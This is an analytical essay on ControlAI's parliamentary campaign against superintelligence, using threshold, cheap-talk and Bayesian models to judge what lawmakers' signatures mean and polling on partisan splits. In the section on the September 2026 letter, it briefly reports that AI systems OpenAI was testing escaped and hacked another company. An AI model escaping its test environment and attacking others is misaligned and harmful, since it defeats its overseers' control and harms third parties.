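Suppose four MPs would each defy their party leaders over AI if at least three of the four did it together. They sit around a square table, and each has told the neighbours on either side, but not the person opposite, that they are willing. Asha therefore knows of three willing people, herself, Bill and Dan, which is enough. But she doesn't know what Cleo told Bill. If Cleo told him she was unwilling, he knows of only two willing people, himself and Asha, and will stay quiet. Asha can't rule this out, so she stays quiet too, and the other three reason the same way. Nobody acts, although all four are willing and each knows of enough others. If each had told the whole table, all four would have rebelled.

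In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argued that a coronation or a parade tells people little that is new, but lets each of them see that everyone else is watching. He applied the same reasoning to advertising. Apple introduced the Macintosh during the 1984 Super Bowl, and a new type of computer is worth more to a buyer who knows that many other people have heard of it.

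A campaigner who carries messages between the four MPs can't easily solve their problem. They would have to trust her, although she has an obvious interest in exaggerating support, and none of them would know whether the others trusted her. Anyone can check a published list, and a signer can't quietly deny being on it.

A web page is a rather weak tool by Chwe's standard, because an MP who reads it can't see who else has read it. Newspapers and debates work better. The Guardian covered the campaign when it passed 100 supporters, and in January 2026 members of the House of Lords raised superintelligence in two debates, where they could watch one another speak and listen. According to García Martínez, public statements like these brought in people ControlAI had never contacted.

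Common knowledge matters most for things lawmakers have to do together, such as rebelling in a vote. Party leaders can punish ten rebels more easily than a hundred, and everyone has to decide at the same time. The list helps would-be rebels estimate how many others might join them. Signing a statement is easier because lawmakers can do it one at a time. An MP who will sign once 20 others have can count the names on the website, without wondering what those 20 know about each other.

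Signatories may still misjudge what the others want. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, Ahmed (2026) reports that Luciana Berger, the Labour peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, said success for her meant formal recognition of the threat, with guardrails, but also "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities". The list of names does not show whether someone signed in the hope of a ban or of a stronger British AI industry.

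### How thresholds decide where a list stops

The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) why similar crowds can behave very differently. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. In Kuran's inequality, a person's threshold is the number of speakers at which the harm to their reputation becomes small enough for them to speak too.

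In each of two hypothetical parliaments of 100 lawmakers, ten members sign without prompting. Everyone else waits until the list reaches a certain length.

| Names a lawmaker must see before signing | Lawmakers in Parliament A | Lawmakers in Parliament B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90 | 10 at each number | 10 at each number |
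| **Final number of signers** | **100** | **20** |

In Parliament A, ten lawmakers sign first, ten more sign once they see those names, another ten sign once they see 20, and so on until everybody has signed. Parliament B is the same except that the ten lawmakers who needed to see 20 names need to see 30. Its list stops at 20 because everyone who hasn't signed is waiting for more names than that.

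The average threshold is 45 in Parliament A and 46 in Parliament B, so the two would look almost the same in an opinion poll. But a journalist who compared the lists would report that one parliament was convinced and the other was not. Less regular patterns of thresholds can produce the same result. Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About six of them act if the standard deviation is 12.2, and nearly all of them act if it is 12.3.

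Campaigners can't see lawmakers' thresholds, so nobody can predict from the first 50 names whether a list will reach 60 or 600. But a stalled list is easier to rescue than it looks. If campaigners in Parliament B persuade any ten of the holdouts in person, the list reaches 30 and then grows to 100, so ten briefings produce 80 signatures. In Parliament A, the campaign would have got the same signatures without those briefings.

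### Whose names to seek first

In this simple model every name counts the same, so a campaigner should start with whoever is easiest to persuade. But real lawmakers care a lot about who has signed.

Well-known supporters help a campaign at the start. Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch, and lgonza credits his support with giving the campaign enormous momentum and press coverage. But the campaign's cause was already popular, with 61 percent of the public wanting a referendum on EU membership, so Johnson's support can't be the whole explanation.

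ControlAI had nobody like Johnson, but it made good use of former ministers. It lists six people at the top of its statement page, starting with Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. California Insider singled out Camrose and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, from more than 100 supporters. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* reported Camrose's view that developers of AI that poses existential risks should have to build in off-switches and accept independent oversight. An MP who knows nothing about AI can reasonably assume that a former AI minister understands it. Former ministers are also easier to recruit than serving ones, who by convention don't join campaigns against their own government. According to Stan, 15 of the 70 or more signatories of the September 2026 letter for a ban were former ministers.

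Names from several parties count for more because lawmakers mostly look for people like themselves. If the first 20 names in Parliament A all belonged to one party, members of the other might ignore them or see them as a reason to stay away, and the list then wouldn't spread beyond the first party. A mixed list is also better evidence, since John McDonnell, from the left of Labour, and Sir Desmond Swayne, from the right of the Conservatives, agree on so little that their shared worry about AI probably doesn't come from party loyalty.

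But names can be spread too thinly. A lawmaker who sees one colleague from each of eight parties may still feel alone. Small groups whose members know each other well can move together, and ControlAI's list contains two likely examples. All four Plaid Cymru MPs are among its first 50 names. Ellie Chowns, a Green, comes 14th, and the other three Greens who won seats in 2024 come 104th, 110th and 115th. Perhaps they followed each other. They may also have already agreed with each other, and opposition MPs lose little by asking the government to regulate.

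A serious disadvantage of publishing a list is that everyone can see when it stops growing. While support is private, a minister has to guess how many MPs care. Once ControlAI has written to every lawmaker in the country and published about 125 names out of roughly 1,700, the minister can see that more than nine in ten have not signed. Many of them never read the email, but the list doesn't distinguish them from those who read it and disagreed.

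Campaigners can reduce this risk by asking for conditional promises. A lawmaker would agree to sign on condition that nothing becomes public until, say, 50 colleagues have agreed too, just as Kickstarter collects no money until a project reaches its target. In Parliament B, where 20 people are waiting for 30 names, a campaigner who collected such promises could publish all 100 names on the same day. If too few lawmakers promised, nobody outside would know. Lawmakers would have to trust the campaigner to keep a secret, and the campaign would give up the early publicity that ControlAI got from its first few names.

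When a list of names stops growing, a campaign can also start a new one. The September letter asked for more than the original statement did, and its 70 or more names looked like new progress, though most of those people had probably signed the statement too.

### Whether the UK list snowballed

García Martínez divides the growth of the UK list into three phases. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, because nobody wanted to go first. The list then grew steadily to 40 or 50 as staff gave more briefings. After that, she says, growth became "non-linear" as supporters introduced their colleagues, meetings became easier to get, and MPs found it easier to join once people they trusted had done so. In February 2026 she wrote that the message was spreading "faster and faster".

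The published totals allow a rough check.

| Period | Total at the end | New names | New names a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to about March 2025 | 24 | 24 | 7 |
| March to 11 November 2025 | 90 | 66 | 8 |
| 11 November to about 10 December 2025 | Just over 100 | About 11 | 11 |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | 112 | About 11 | 5 |
| February to 5 May 2026 | 125 | 13 | 5 |
| 5 May to 30 July 2026 | "More than 125" | At least 1 | Unknown |

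The first total is the least certain. ControlAI's *Our Campaign* mentions 24 "UK MPs and Officials" who supported its statement, but gives no date and doesn't quote the text. It is probably an early count of the same list, since García Martínez quotes only the current wording in her account of the campaign. In May 2025 she reported that one in three of the 70 or so lawmakers she had met had signed, which also comes to about 24, so the figure could date from any time between March and May. If it dates from May, the first rate falls to about 4 a month and the second rises to 11, which would better fit her account of a slow start.

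The later totals are more reliable. On 11 November 2025 ControlAI (2025) announced Lord Goldsmith as the 90th supporter, less than a week after announcing that it had 85. California Insider reported that the list passed 100 in the week of 11 December, and Miotti told its reporter that more were joining every week. Alfour counted 112 supporters in February, and lgonza counted 125 on 5 May.

The list grew a little faster each period until December 2025, and then the rate halved. By the time García Martínez wrote that the message was spreading faster and faster, signatures were coming in more slowly. She also had in mind the MPs who had begun to call for a prohibition in debates and articles, but a snowball effect should have sped up signatures too.

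It is unclear how the total changed after May. Ahmed's "more than 125" could mean 126 or many more, because ControlAI updates its round numbers slowly. It still claimed "100+" supporters above a list of 120 different names. The latest total, on ControlAI's home page, is "over 125". That page must date from June 2026 or later, because it also counts more than 30 supporters of the Canadian statement, which came out in June. Miotti has written of "130+ lawmakers" who support ControlAI's "campaigns", a figure that may include the Canadians.

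### Why the list slowed

Staff held fewer briefings. Alfour counted more than 150 briefed lawmakers in February 2026, up from about 70 in May 2025, or about nine more a month. By early May 2026 the number of meetings had risen to just over 160, or about four more a month. The figures are too round for an exact comparison, but they suggest that ControlAI was recruiting less actively when the list's growth slowed.

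The same figures contain the best evidence that support was spreading on its own. ControlAI gained about 24 signatures over the first 70 or so briefings, 88 over the next 80, and 13 over the ten or so after that. The rate rose from about one signature for every three briefings to slightly more than one for each. Seeing colleagues' names could explain the rise, but so could other things. Some lawmakers may have taken months to answer an early request. Miotti says that staff improve the briefing every week. García Martínez points to the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development, which would have made lawmakers more receptive regardless of who had signed.

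The slowdown also came mostly from outside Westminster. Lord Goldsmith is the 91st name on ControlAI's page, which suggests that the names are in roughly the order in which people signed. If so, 29 of the first 91 signers sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures, and only three more from those legislatures signed in the next six months. Over the same six months, the number of MPs and peers rose from 62 to 93, or about five a month, which was about the same rate as before mid-November 2025. The order can't be exact, since a critic on LessWrong found 35 MPs when the total stood at 112, and the first 112 names on the page include 39. Even allowing for that, growth at Westminster looks much more steady than self-reinforcing.

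Recruitment outside Westminster might have stopped for ordinary reasons. Scotland and Wales were preparing for elections in May 2026, and ControlAI had begun to want things that only Westminster could provide. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea Miotti (2026) described 2026 as the year to turn the UK campaign's momentum into policy. Staff working on Alex Sobel's amendment, for example, had less time for new briefings. Parliament also took breaks at Christmas, in February and at Easter.

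The list may also have slowed because ControlAI had already reached the easiest people to persuade. The totals don't rule this out. This explanation would be the worst one for the strategy, because more staff wouldn't fix the problem.

Canada is a second, smaller test. Miotti argues that success compounds across countries as well as within them. He says each country makes the next "(slightly)" easier, since staff in Canada, Germany and the US could begin by mentioning dozens of British supporters. The Canadian campaign gained fewer than two supporters a month between June and late November 2026, even though the Bloc Québécois backed it from the start.

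ControlAI could cheaply test whether seeing colleagues' names leads more lawmakers to sign. Staff could email the same request to the roughly 1,500 UK lawmakers who have never had a briefing, and list the signers from the recipient's party in a random half of the emails. If 37 lawmakers signed in the half that saw names and 15 in the other, the names would almost certainly have made the difference. If the numbers were about equal, the campaign would have to plan on winning every signature through its own work.

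### How long a majority would take

About half of the 93 Westminster signers in May 2026 were MPs, so ControlAI had signed up roughly 46 MPs in 16 months, or 2.9 a month. A majority of the 650 seats in the Commons is 326, so ControlAI would need another 280. At that rate, getting them would take about eight more years, until the middle of 2034. García Martínez and her colleagues say that superintelligent AI could arrive before 2030.

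The task is harder than this sum makes it look. The law allows up to 95 MPs to be ministers at one time, and ministers are unlikely to sign, so ControlAI could need nearly 60 percent of the other MPs. A group can also lose many of its MPs at an election. The Conservative Environment Network shrank from a peak of more than 130 MPs to 49 after the Conservatives lost the 2024 general election. Britain must hold another general election by August 2029, so a campaign that takes eight years will have to replace every signer who loses a seat.

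To win a majority before that election, ControlAI would have to recruit about seven MPs a month from May 2026 onwards, two and a half times its rate so far. That wouldn't take a cascade. Three people did nearly all the UK parliamentary work, so seven or eight working at the same pace could do it, and ControlAI's proposed $50 million budget would easily cover them. But this assumes that the 300th MP is as easy to persuade as the 30th. The nearest comparison is discouraging, since Zero Hour's 192 MPs are still far short of a majority.

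One of the eight campaigns that lgonza studied did win the support of a majority of MPs. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which called for a climate change law, got 412 MPs to sign a Commons motion. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations joined the campaign. The government included a Climate Change Bill in its programme 18 months after the launch. Signing a motion is easy for an MP, but the comparison suggests that pressure from voters does more than briefings to win a majority.

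Campaigns have also got results from governments without the support of most MPs. The People's Pledge had only 87 MPs, and lgonza thinks it contributed to the referendum that followed. At its present pace, ControlAI would reach 87 around July 2027. However, many of the MPs who wanted that referendum had already voted against their own leaders, while most of ControlAI's signers have never had to choose between their party and the statement.

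## Testing whether a signature is cheap talk

Signing has done most signers so little harm that a sceptic can dismiss the whole list as cheap talk. UK signers asked only for regulation, so they could vote against a ban on superintelligence without breaking a promise.

The cheap talk objection is stronger against a signature alone than against everything the signers have done. Some of them have since given speeches, backed an amendment or written to the prime minister, and outsiders can compare the list of signers with the list of those who took these steps.

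### Why a free message can still be informative

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gave the standard analysis of cheap talk in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a speaker knows something that a listener needs to make a decision, and the speaker can say anything without penalty. They showed that if the two want similar enough things, the listener can still learn something, though only roughly.

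Suppose each MP's concern about superintelligence is a number between 0 and 1 that only the MP knows, with every value equally likely. A campaigner wants to give each MP an amount of help, such as drafting and publicity, equal to that MP's concern. Each MP would like 0.1 more help than that, because MPs enjoy publicity. But no MP wants unlimited help, because campaigners expect work in return.

Signing can sort these MPs into two groups even though it is free. If every MP with concern above 0.3 signs, the average concern is 0.65 among signers and 0.15 among the rest, and the campaigner gives help in those amounts. An MP at 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, and so is indifferent between signing and not signing. MPs with less concern prefer the smaller amount and those with more prefer the larger, so nobody gains by lying.

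The sorting is crude, however, because a signature doesn't distinguish an MP at 0.35 from one at 1. No other free message could do so in this example either. If MPs wanted 0.25 more help than their concern justified, all of them would sign, and a signature would give no information about how concerned an MP was.

A message that takes almost no effort to send is therefore informative only if some people decline to send it. Slightly more than half of the UK lawmakers who came to a ControlAI briefing uncommitted declined to sign, though it would have taken them a minute, so signing does distinguish some lawmakers from others. Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, made a less informative statement when he told a committee of MPs in November 2026 that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Hardly any politician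 would refuse to say that, and it is compatible with almost any policy.

### What politicians gain by taking a position

In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), political scientist David Mayhew argued that members of Congress who want to be re-elected spend much of their time taking positions, that is, making public statements that voters will like. Voters reward the position itself, so a senator can denounce a war every month, lose every vote on it and still become more popular at home.

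A signer may be sincere and still think that signing was enough, which is a more awkward possibility for ControlAI than insincerity. The problem remains when signers do something that looks harder, such as backing a private member's bill. Pinsent Masons notes that these bills, which backbenchers introduce without government support, very rarely become law because Parliament has so little time for them. An MP can back one to please worried constituents and never have to answer for its effects.

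Mayhew's account only partly fits Westminster. Few British voters choose an MP because of AI, so signing wins few votes. About half of ControlAI's Westminster signers are peers, who are unelected. A peer's signature is therefore less likely to be electioneering, but voters can't punish a peer who goes back on it.

### When breaking a pledge is costly

A pledge stops being cheap talk if the politician loses something by breaking it. In survey experiments, Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling found that voters think worse of politicians who break a pledge than of those who do the same thing without having promised anything. Tomz had earlier found a similar effect in foreign policy, in an experiment published in 2007. Americans read about either a president who threatened to use force and then backed down or one who stayed out from the start. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher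 for the president who backed down.

That penalty applies only among people who hear about the broken promise. Suppose 2 percent of a constituency's voters learn that their MP signed a statement on AI and then voted the other way, and the full 16-point penalty turns into lost votes. The MP would lose about 0.3 percent of the vote, or roughly 150 votes where 45,000 people turn out. Few MPs have a majority that small, although Neil Duncan-Jordan, a signer, won Poole by 18 votes in 2024.

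Opponents can make the penalty for breaking a pledge much larger by quoting it. Before the 2010 general election, Liberal Democrat leader Nick Clegg and hundreds of his party's candidates signed a students' union pledge to vote against any rise in university tuition fees. The party then joined a coalition government, and that December only 21 of its 57 MPs voted against raising the maximum fee to £9,000. Students and rival parties circulated photographs of Clegg with the signed pledge for years. In 2015 the party fell to eight seats. Voters had other grievances too, but few British politicians have been hurt more by breaking a pledge.

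Breaking the pledge was politically damaging, so signing it was not cheap talk, but most of the MPs broke it anyway because their leaders had made a deal. ControlAI's signers would face the same pressure if ministers opposed a ban.

They would also find it easier to change sides. The students' pledge named a vote and said how the signer would cast it, whereas someone who signs ControlAI's UK statement makes a prediction without promising to do anything. Even Labour's manifesto promise of binding regulation has not obviously constrained the government. In September 2026 a minister described a policy of leaving most AI to existing regulators (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Canadian text is harder to back out of, because a signer who voted against negotiating a prohibition would flatly contradict it.

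### How far a signature should change an estimate

Bayes' theorem gives a way to say how much a signature is worth as evidence. Call a lawmaker strongly committed if they would defy their party leaders to get a ban, and suppose that one lawmaker in ten is like this. Suppose that after a briefing 80 percent of the committed sign, and so do 40 percent of the others, who are polite, mildly worried or glad of the publicity. The chance that a signer is strongly committed is then

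(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.08 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 18 percent.

Economists call an act a costly signal if it has a downside for the person doing it, such as a lawmaker annoying the party whips, who enforce discipline in votes. Suppose 40 percent of committed lawmakers would do this and only 2 percent of the others.

| Out of 1,000 lawmakers | Strongly committed (100) | Others (900) | Committed share of those who act |
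|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the statement | 80 | 360 | 18% |
| Take the costly step | 40 | 18 | 69% |

The harder step is much better evidence of commitment than the signature, even though half as many committed lawmakers take it. This is because committed lawmakers are 20 times as likely as uncommitted ones to take the harder step, but only twice as likely to sign. If 10 percent of the uncommitted took the harder step too, the chance that a lawmaker who takes it is committed would drop from 69 percent to 31. So an act can be tiring or time-consuming and still prove little, if people who don't care about superintelligence are nearly as willing to do it.

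We learn very little about a lawmaker's commitment when they don't take the costly step. In the example, 942 lawmakers don't take it. Of these, 60 are committed, or about 6 percent, which is only slightly below the 10 percent we started with.

All these rates are invented. They imply that 44 percent of briefed lawmakers sign, which is close to the 48.5 percent that lgonza reports for ControlAI's UK meetings. But the match is weak support for them, because other assumptions fit as well. If 30 percent of lawmakers were strongly committed, and 80 percent of that group and 30 percent of the rest signed, the sign-up rate would be 45 percent and more than half of all signers would be committed. We can only distinguish these two parliaments by what signers do later, because their sign-up rates are nearly the same.

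### A LessWrong commenter's check

In February 2026, a LessWrong commenter tried a simple version of this test in reply to Alfour's claim that 112 lawmakers' signatures showed his approach was working. The commenter counted 35 MPs among the signatories, picked five at random and searched online for what each had said about AI. One, Ben Lake, had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four, the commenter found either nothing or remarks about deepfakes, AI-made nude images and the climate impact of data centres.

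The commenter then found a baseline, an early day motion from 3 February with 33 signatures. MPs sign such motions to show support, and the House almost never debates them. This one was unrelated to ControlAI and had collected nearly as many MPs' signatures in a few weeks as ControlAI had in more than a year. The commenter took this to mean that a fair number of MPs dislike AI in general, and that getting 35 of them to sign something critical of it isn't very hard or very important.

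The baseline is the stronger part of the argument, because anyone who cites 35 MPs as an achievement has to explain why the baseline of 33 is not one. The sample of five is too small to show much, since one hit in five is compatible with a true rate between 1 and 72 percent. An online search can also miss a speech in a thinly reported debate.

Alfour replied that he had not written an impact report, and that the commenter had overlooked two debates in the House of Lords that January, one on extinction and one on a moratorium. The commenter apologised for forgetting them but was unimpressed, saying that the Lords has little power and debates an estimated five to ten issues each working day. At that rate, the two debates would be among 80 to 160 in a month with about 16 sitting days.

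Alfour's better answer is his hope that signing leads lawmakers to take harder and harder public steps. This is testable, because if he is right, signers should go on to take such steps much more often than lawmakers who never signed.

The commenter had also asked whether any MP counted AI takeover among their top five issues, and guessed that none did. By the end of the year there were two plausible candidates, Alex Sobel and Lake. Lake was the only one of the five whose speech had turned up. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, reported that he was due to open the first debate on the subject in the Commons chamber on 19 November, and would ask for binding regulation and limits on "runaway machine intelligence". Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, had announced a debate with similar aims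 for 26 October, perhaps the same one before it was rescheduled.

### Speeches and questions

The first step harder than signing is to speak about the risk in one's own name. Miotti and colleagues counted 21 UK declarations. One lawmaker can make several, so at most about one signer in six had made one. Their count leaves out speeches on deepfakes, which the commenter kept finding.

Some declarations go well beyond the UK statement. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that republishes the parliamentary record, a peer urged the government in the Lords on 8 January 2026 to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in Britain and to champion an international ban. The UK statement lacks this direct acknowledgment of the extinction threat.

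Campaigners can make these steps easier, though. The peer's requests closely resemble ControlAI's. Lord Hunt, a signer who opened the debate on a moratorium three weeks later, thanked ControlAI for "the support it is giving me", according to Parallel Parliament. If a campaign finds the subject, supplies the facts and suggests the requests, a mildly interested peer may be nearly as willing to speak as a committed one. Speaking still commits the peer to more than signing does, because reporters can quote the speech and colleagues can ask about it.

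Asking ministers a question is even easier, but lawmakers who do so have at least returned to the subject. Baroness Berger, who leads the campaign in Parliament, asked the government in February when it expected superintelligence and how it would affect Britain (Parallel Parliament has the exchange). Lord Goldsmith signed the letter asking for a ban, dated 11 September, and tabled a question about international rules for superintelligence the same day.

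### The amendment of March 2026

Sobel's amendment, which would have let ministers shut down data centres in an AI emergency, allows the best comparison between signers and non-signers, because its co-sponsors and ControlAI's supporters are both listed publicly. UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* lists 11 co-sponsors. Eight were on ControlAI's supporter list in May: Ben Lake, Chris Bloore, Dawn Butler, John Whitby, John McDonnell, Brian Leishman, Neil Duncan-Jordan and Sir Desmond Swayne. Samantha Niblett, George Freeman and Iqbal Mohamed were not.

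Nine of the 44 MPs on the supporter list, including Sobel, backed the amendment (20 percent), compared with three of the 606 other MPs (0.5 percent). Signers were therefore about 40 times as likely as non-signers to back it, so signatures are unlikely to be just noise. However, 35 of the 44 signers did not back it.

The ratio of 40 probably overstates how much a signature means. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* explains that ControlAI worked with Sobel on the amendment. They would naturally have approached existing signatories first, and nobody appears to have published how many MPs they asked. The supporter list also has no dates, so an MP might have signed because of the amendment. That seems unusual, though. If the names are roughly in order of signing, eight of the nine signed before ControlAI reached 112 supporters in February, and only Bloore, at 113th, signed later.

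Six of the 21 MPs in the second half of the list, who signed more recently, backed the amendment, compared with three of the 23 in the first half. These numbers are too small to rule out chance. If the pattern is real, interest may fade after signing, and ControlAI would do well to return to its early supporters before looking for new ones.

Whether the 20 percent is good news depends on how hard it was to co-sponsor. If it was as hard as the difficult step in the example, which 40 percent of committed lawmakers take and 2 percent of the others, about half of the MPs who signed would have to be strongly committed to produce nine co-sponsors. If the rate for committed lawmakers is still 40 percent but 15 percent of uncommitted signers would co-sponsor if a colleague asked, about 22 percent of signers would be committed, not far above the 18 percent estimated from the signature alone.

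The second figure is probably closer to the truth. Seven of the co-sponsors were Labour MPs proposing to change a Labour government's bill, which takes a little nerve. But backbenchers do this often and at no great risk, and as of June the Commons had not considered the amendment, so none of them had yet needed to vote for it against the whips.

### The letter of September 2026

Over 70 MPs and peers went further on policy when they asked Burnham to support Sobel's bill for a ban, which the government opposed. They too were signing as part of a large group. Signing carried a political risk for a Labour MP, because it meant publicly urging the prime minister to adopt a policy he had not chosen, but almost none for an opposition peer.

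Four of the five signatories whom Stan named besides Sobel had also signed the statement. If the same proportion held for all 70, about 56 of them would be signers, or 60 percent of the 93 signers in Westminster. But with a sample of five, the true share of the 70 could be anywhere from 28 to 99 percent. Journalists also pick famous names, so the five may not be representative. Four of them sit in the Lords, so the sample shows almost nothing about how many MPs signed.

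The letter drew far more names than the amendment, partly because peers could sign it. Events had also made the subject easier to raise. Sobel's PoliticsHome article, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, opens with OpenAI's admission that AI systems it was testing had escaped and hacked another company. After news like that, a lawmaker needs less conviction to ask for a ban, so signing the letter in September is weaker evidence of commitment than signing it in January would have been.

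The record of individual lawmakers is more informative than the totals.

| | Signed the statement | Own speech, article or question | Backed the March amendment | Named as signing the September letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Sobel, MP | Yes | Articles, and a bill for a ban | Led it | The letter supports his bill |
| Ben Lake, MP | Yes | Speech, and a debate he was due to lead | Yes | No |
| John McDonnell, MP | Yes | None found | Yes | Yes |
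| Lord Goldsmith | Yes | Written question | Commons only | Yes |
| Baroness Berger | Yes | Oral question | Commons only | No |
| Iqbal Mohamed, MP | No | Opened a debate on AI safety | Yes | No |

A "no" in the last column means only that Stan did not name the person. Sobel is the clearest example of the sequence Alfour hopes for. He is 35th on the supporter list, defended the call for regulation in a December 2025 LabourList article, led the amendment in March and introduced a Commons bill for a ban in September.

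Mohamed is the opposite case. He never joined the list, but he opened a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025, as Parallel Parliament's *AI safety* (2025) records, and co-sponsored the amendment three months later. Anyone judging MPs by the list alone would have missed him.

### A checklist for judging any signer

Answering these questions from public records takes about half an hour per lawmaker. The answers matter more to a campaigner choosing whom to rely on than to a journalist writing about the total.

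1. **Could they vote against a ban without contradicting what they signed?** A UK signer could. A Canadian signer would have trouble.
2. **Have they described the danger in their own words?** Search the parliamentary record and the local paper for "superintelligence" and "extinction". A speech about deepfakes doesn't count. Finding nothing should lower the estimate only a little, because many committed people are busy with other things.
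3. **Have they come back to the subject?** Two acts several months apart are better evidence than two in the same week, which may both follow from one briefing or one headline.
4. **Who did the work?** If the campaign wrote the text and asked for the name, a mildly interested lawmaker might easily have agreed. An MP who applies for a debate or introduces a bill has to spend scarce time on it.
5. **Whom did it annoy?** A Labour MP who asks a Labour prime minister to change course risks more than a Conservative who asks the same thing. Peers who have left party politics risk least of all.
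6. **What do they want done?** Berger has returned to the subject repeatedly, and Ahmed quotes her as saying that global regulation "must urgently be the goal". But she also wants Britain to have powerful AI of its own, and a campaigner counting votes for a ban should ask her how the two fit together.
7. **Would someone who didn't care have done the same?** This is the question behind the other six. For an email to ControlAI the answer is often yes. For a vote against the party whip on a bill that might pass, it is almost always no.

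## Preventing a partisan backlash

Lawmakers usually vote with their party, which could work against a ban. If one party adopts the ban as its cause, the other may oppose it for that reason alone. The opposing party's lawmakers would then stop signing, and those who had already signed would have to explain themselves to colleagues.

### Why the parties might agree

Miotti and colleagues expect the issue to stay nonpartisan because superintelligence would kill people of every party. They think only a tiny minority would knowingly risk extinction to get it, so opponents of a ban will struggle to set one group of voters against another.

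They are right that no party represents people who want to die. But voters can agree about that and still disagree about a ban. To a voter, a ban is worth having when

*pL > C*

where *L* is how bad extinction would be, *p* is how much the ban would lower its probability, and *C* is what the ban would cost. Miotti and his co-authors show only that everybody puts *L* very high. A voter who thinks AI companies exaggerate the danger puts *p* near zero. So does a voter who expects China to break the treaty, since superintelligence would arrive anyway, and this voter also counts Chinese dominance as part of *C*.

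Covid-19 is a discouraging precedent. The virus infected people of every party, yet within months Americans were dividing along party lines over masks, and later over vaccines. Unlike with Covid-19, nobody could hope to escape extinction, but this matters only to people who already think extinction could happen.

Voters already disagree about the trade-offs of a ban. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which most Americans feared that AI could destroy humanity but split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. Trump voters were especially likely to care about keeping the lead over China. A ban would also need a strong regulator and a treaty, and Republicans tend to be warier of both.

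### How an issue becomes partisan

Few voters can work out *p* for themselves, so many rely on politicians' known positions, which political scientists call cues. A politician who says they fear superintelligence gives voters who trust them a reason to fear it too, but gives voters who dislike them a reason to suspect a trick.

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that this kind of suspicion did much to turn Republicans against climate science. They combined nearly 200 polls to measure Americans' scepticism about climate change from 1986 to 2014. They also used automated analysis of news coverage to track possible influences on opinion, including how often each party's politicians appeared. Scepticism moved with the politicians' cues, especially those from Democrats, among Republicans as well as the general public. Something else could have caused both trends, so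 they also tested party cues in an experiment with 3,000 Americans. They concluded that cues from the opposing party matter a great deal.

If they are right, the Democrats who spoke most about climate change helped create their own opposition, and a senator who warns about AI could do the same without saying anything false.

News coverage of party disputes shapes public opinion on some subjects but not others. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compared two scientific findings that many American conservatives doubt. Conservatives who followed the news closely were more sceptical about climate change, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution. In the 1990s, before journalists covered climate change as a party fight, politically attentive conservatives trusted climate scientists. Most people will hear about superintelligence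 from the news rather than from their church or family, so opinion on it will probably form more as it did on climate change than on evolution.

A single story does little damage. *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte, 2025) found that party cues in real news reports barely changed most people's views on policy. Merkley and Stecula's climate study may have found a larger effect because the damage builds up over years of coverage, or it may have overestimated the effect.

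*Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Guisinger and Saunders, 2016) reports nine survey experiments on international issues such as the rise of China and the use of force. When the parties had not divided over an issue, messages from any expert could shift opinion, even an expert from the other party, but when they had divided, only messages with a party label worked. Scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton can therefore persuade voters of either party about extinction now, but might lose that ability once the parties take sides.

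### American opinion in 2026

In autumn 2026, voters had not yet divided much along party lines over AI safety. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, has the clearest figures by party.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put safety first in AI | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| Put innovation first | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | 15% |
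| Disapprove of it | 86% | 18% | 50% |
| Not sure about it | 10% | 42% | 36% |

The parties are seven points apart on safety, about the largest gap chance could plausibly produce if the pollsters reached some 350 people from each party. They are 36 points apart on Trump's handling of AI. The questions differ in more than the president's name, but the contrast suggests that opinion could split quickly if voters came to see AI safety as a question about Trump. The 42 percent of Republicans who had no opinion on his handling of AI could still side with him or against him.

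Other polls from 2026 agree that caution is popular in both parties:

- Voters of both parties wanted more regulation in June, according to Cawley (2026), in *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*.
- In July, a survey covered by Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations*, found strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test for developers.
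- In October 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).
- Over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, as Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported just before the midterms.

Voters also had no settled view of which party handles AI better. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant advantage for the Democrats, although Rasmussen's polls usually lean Republican.

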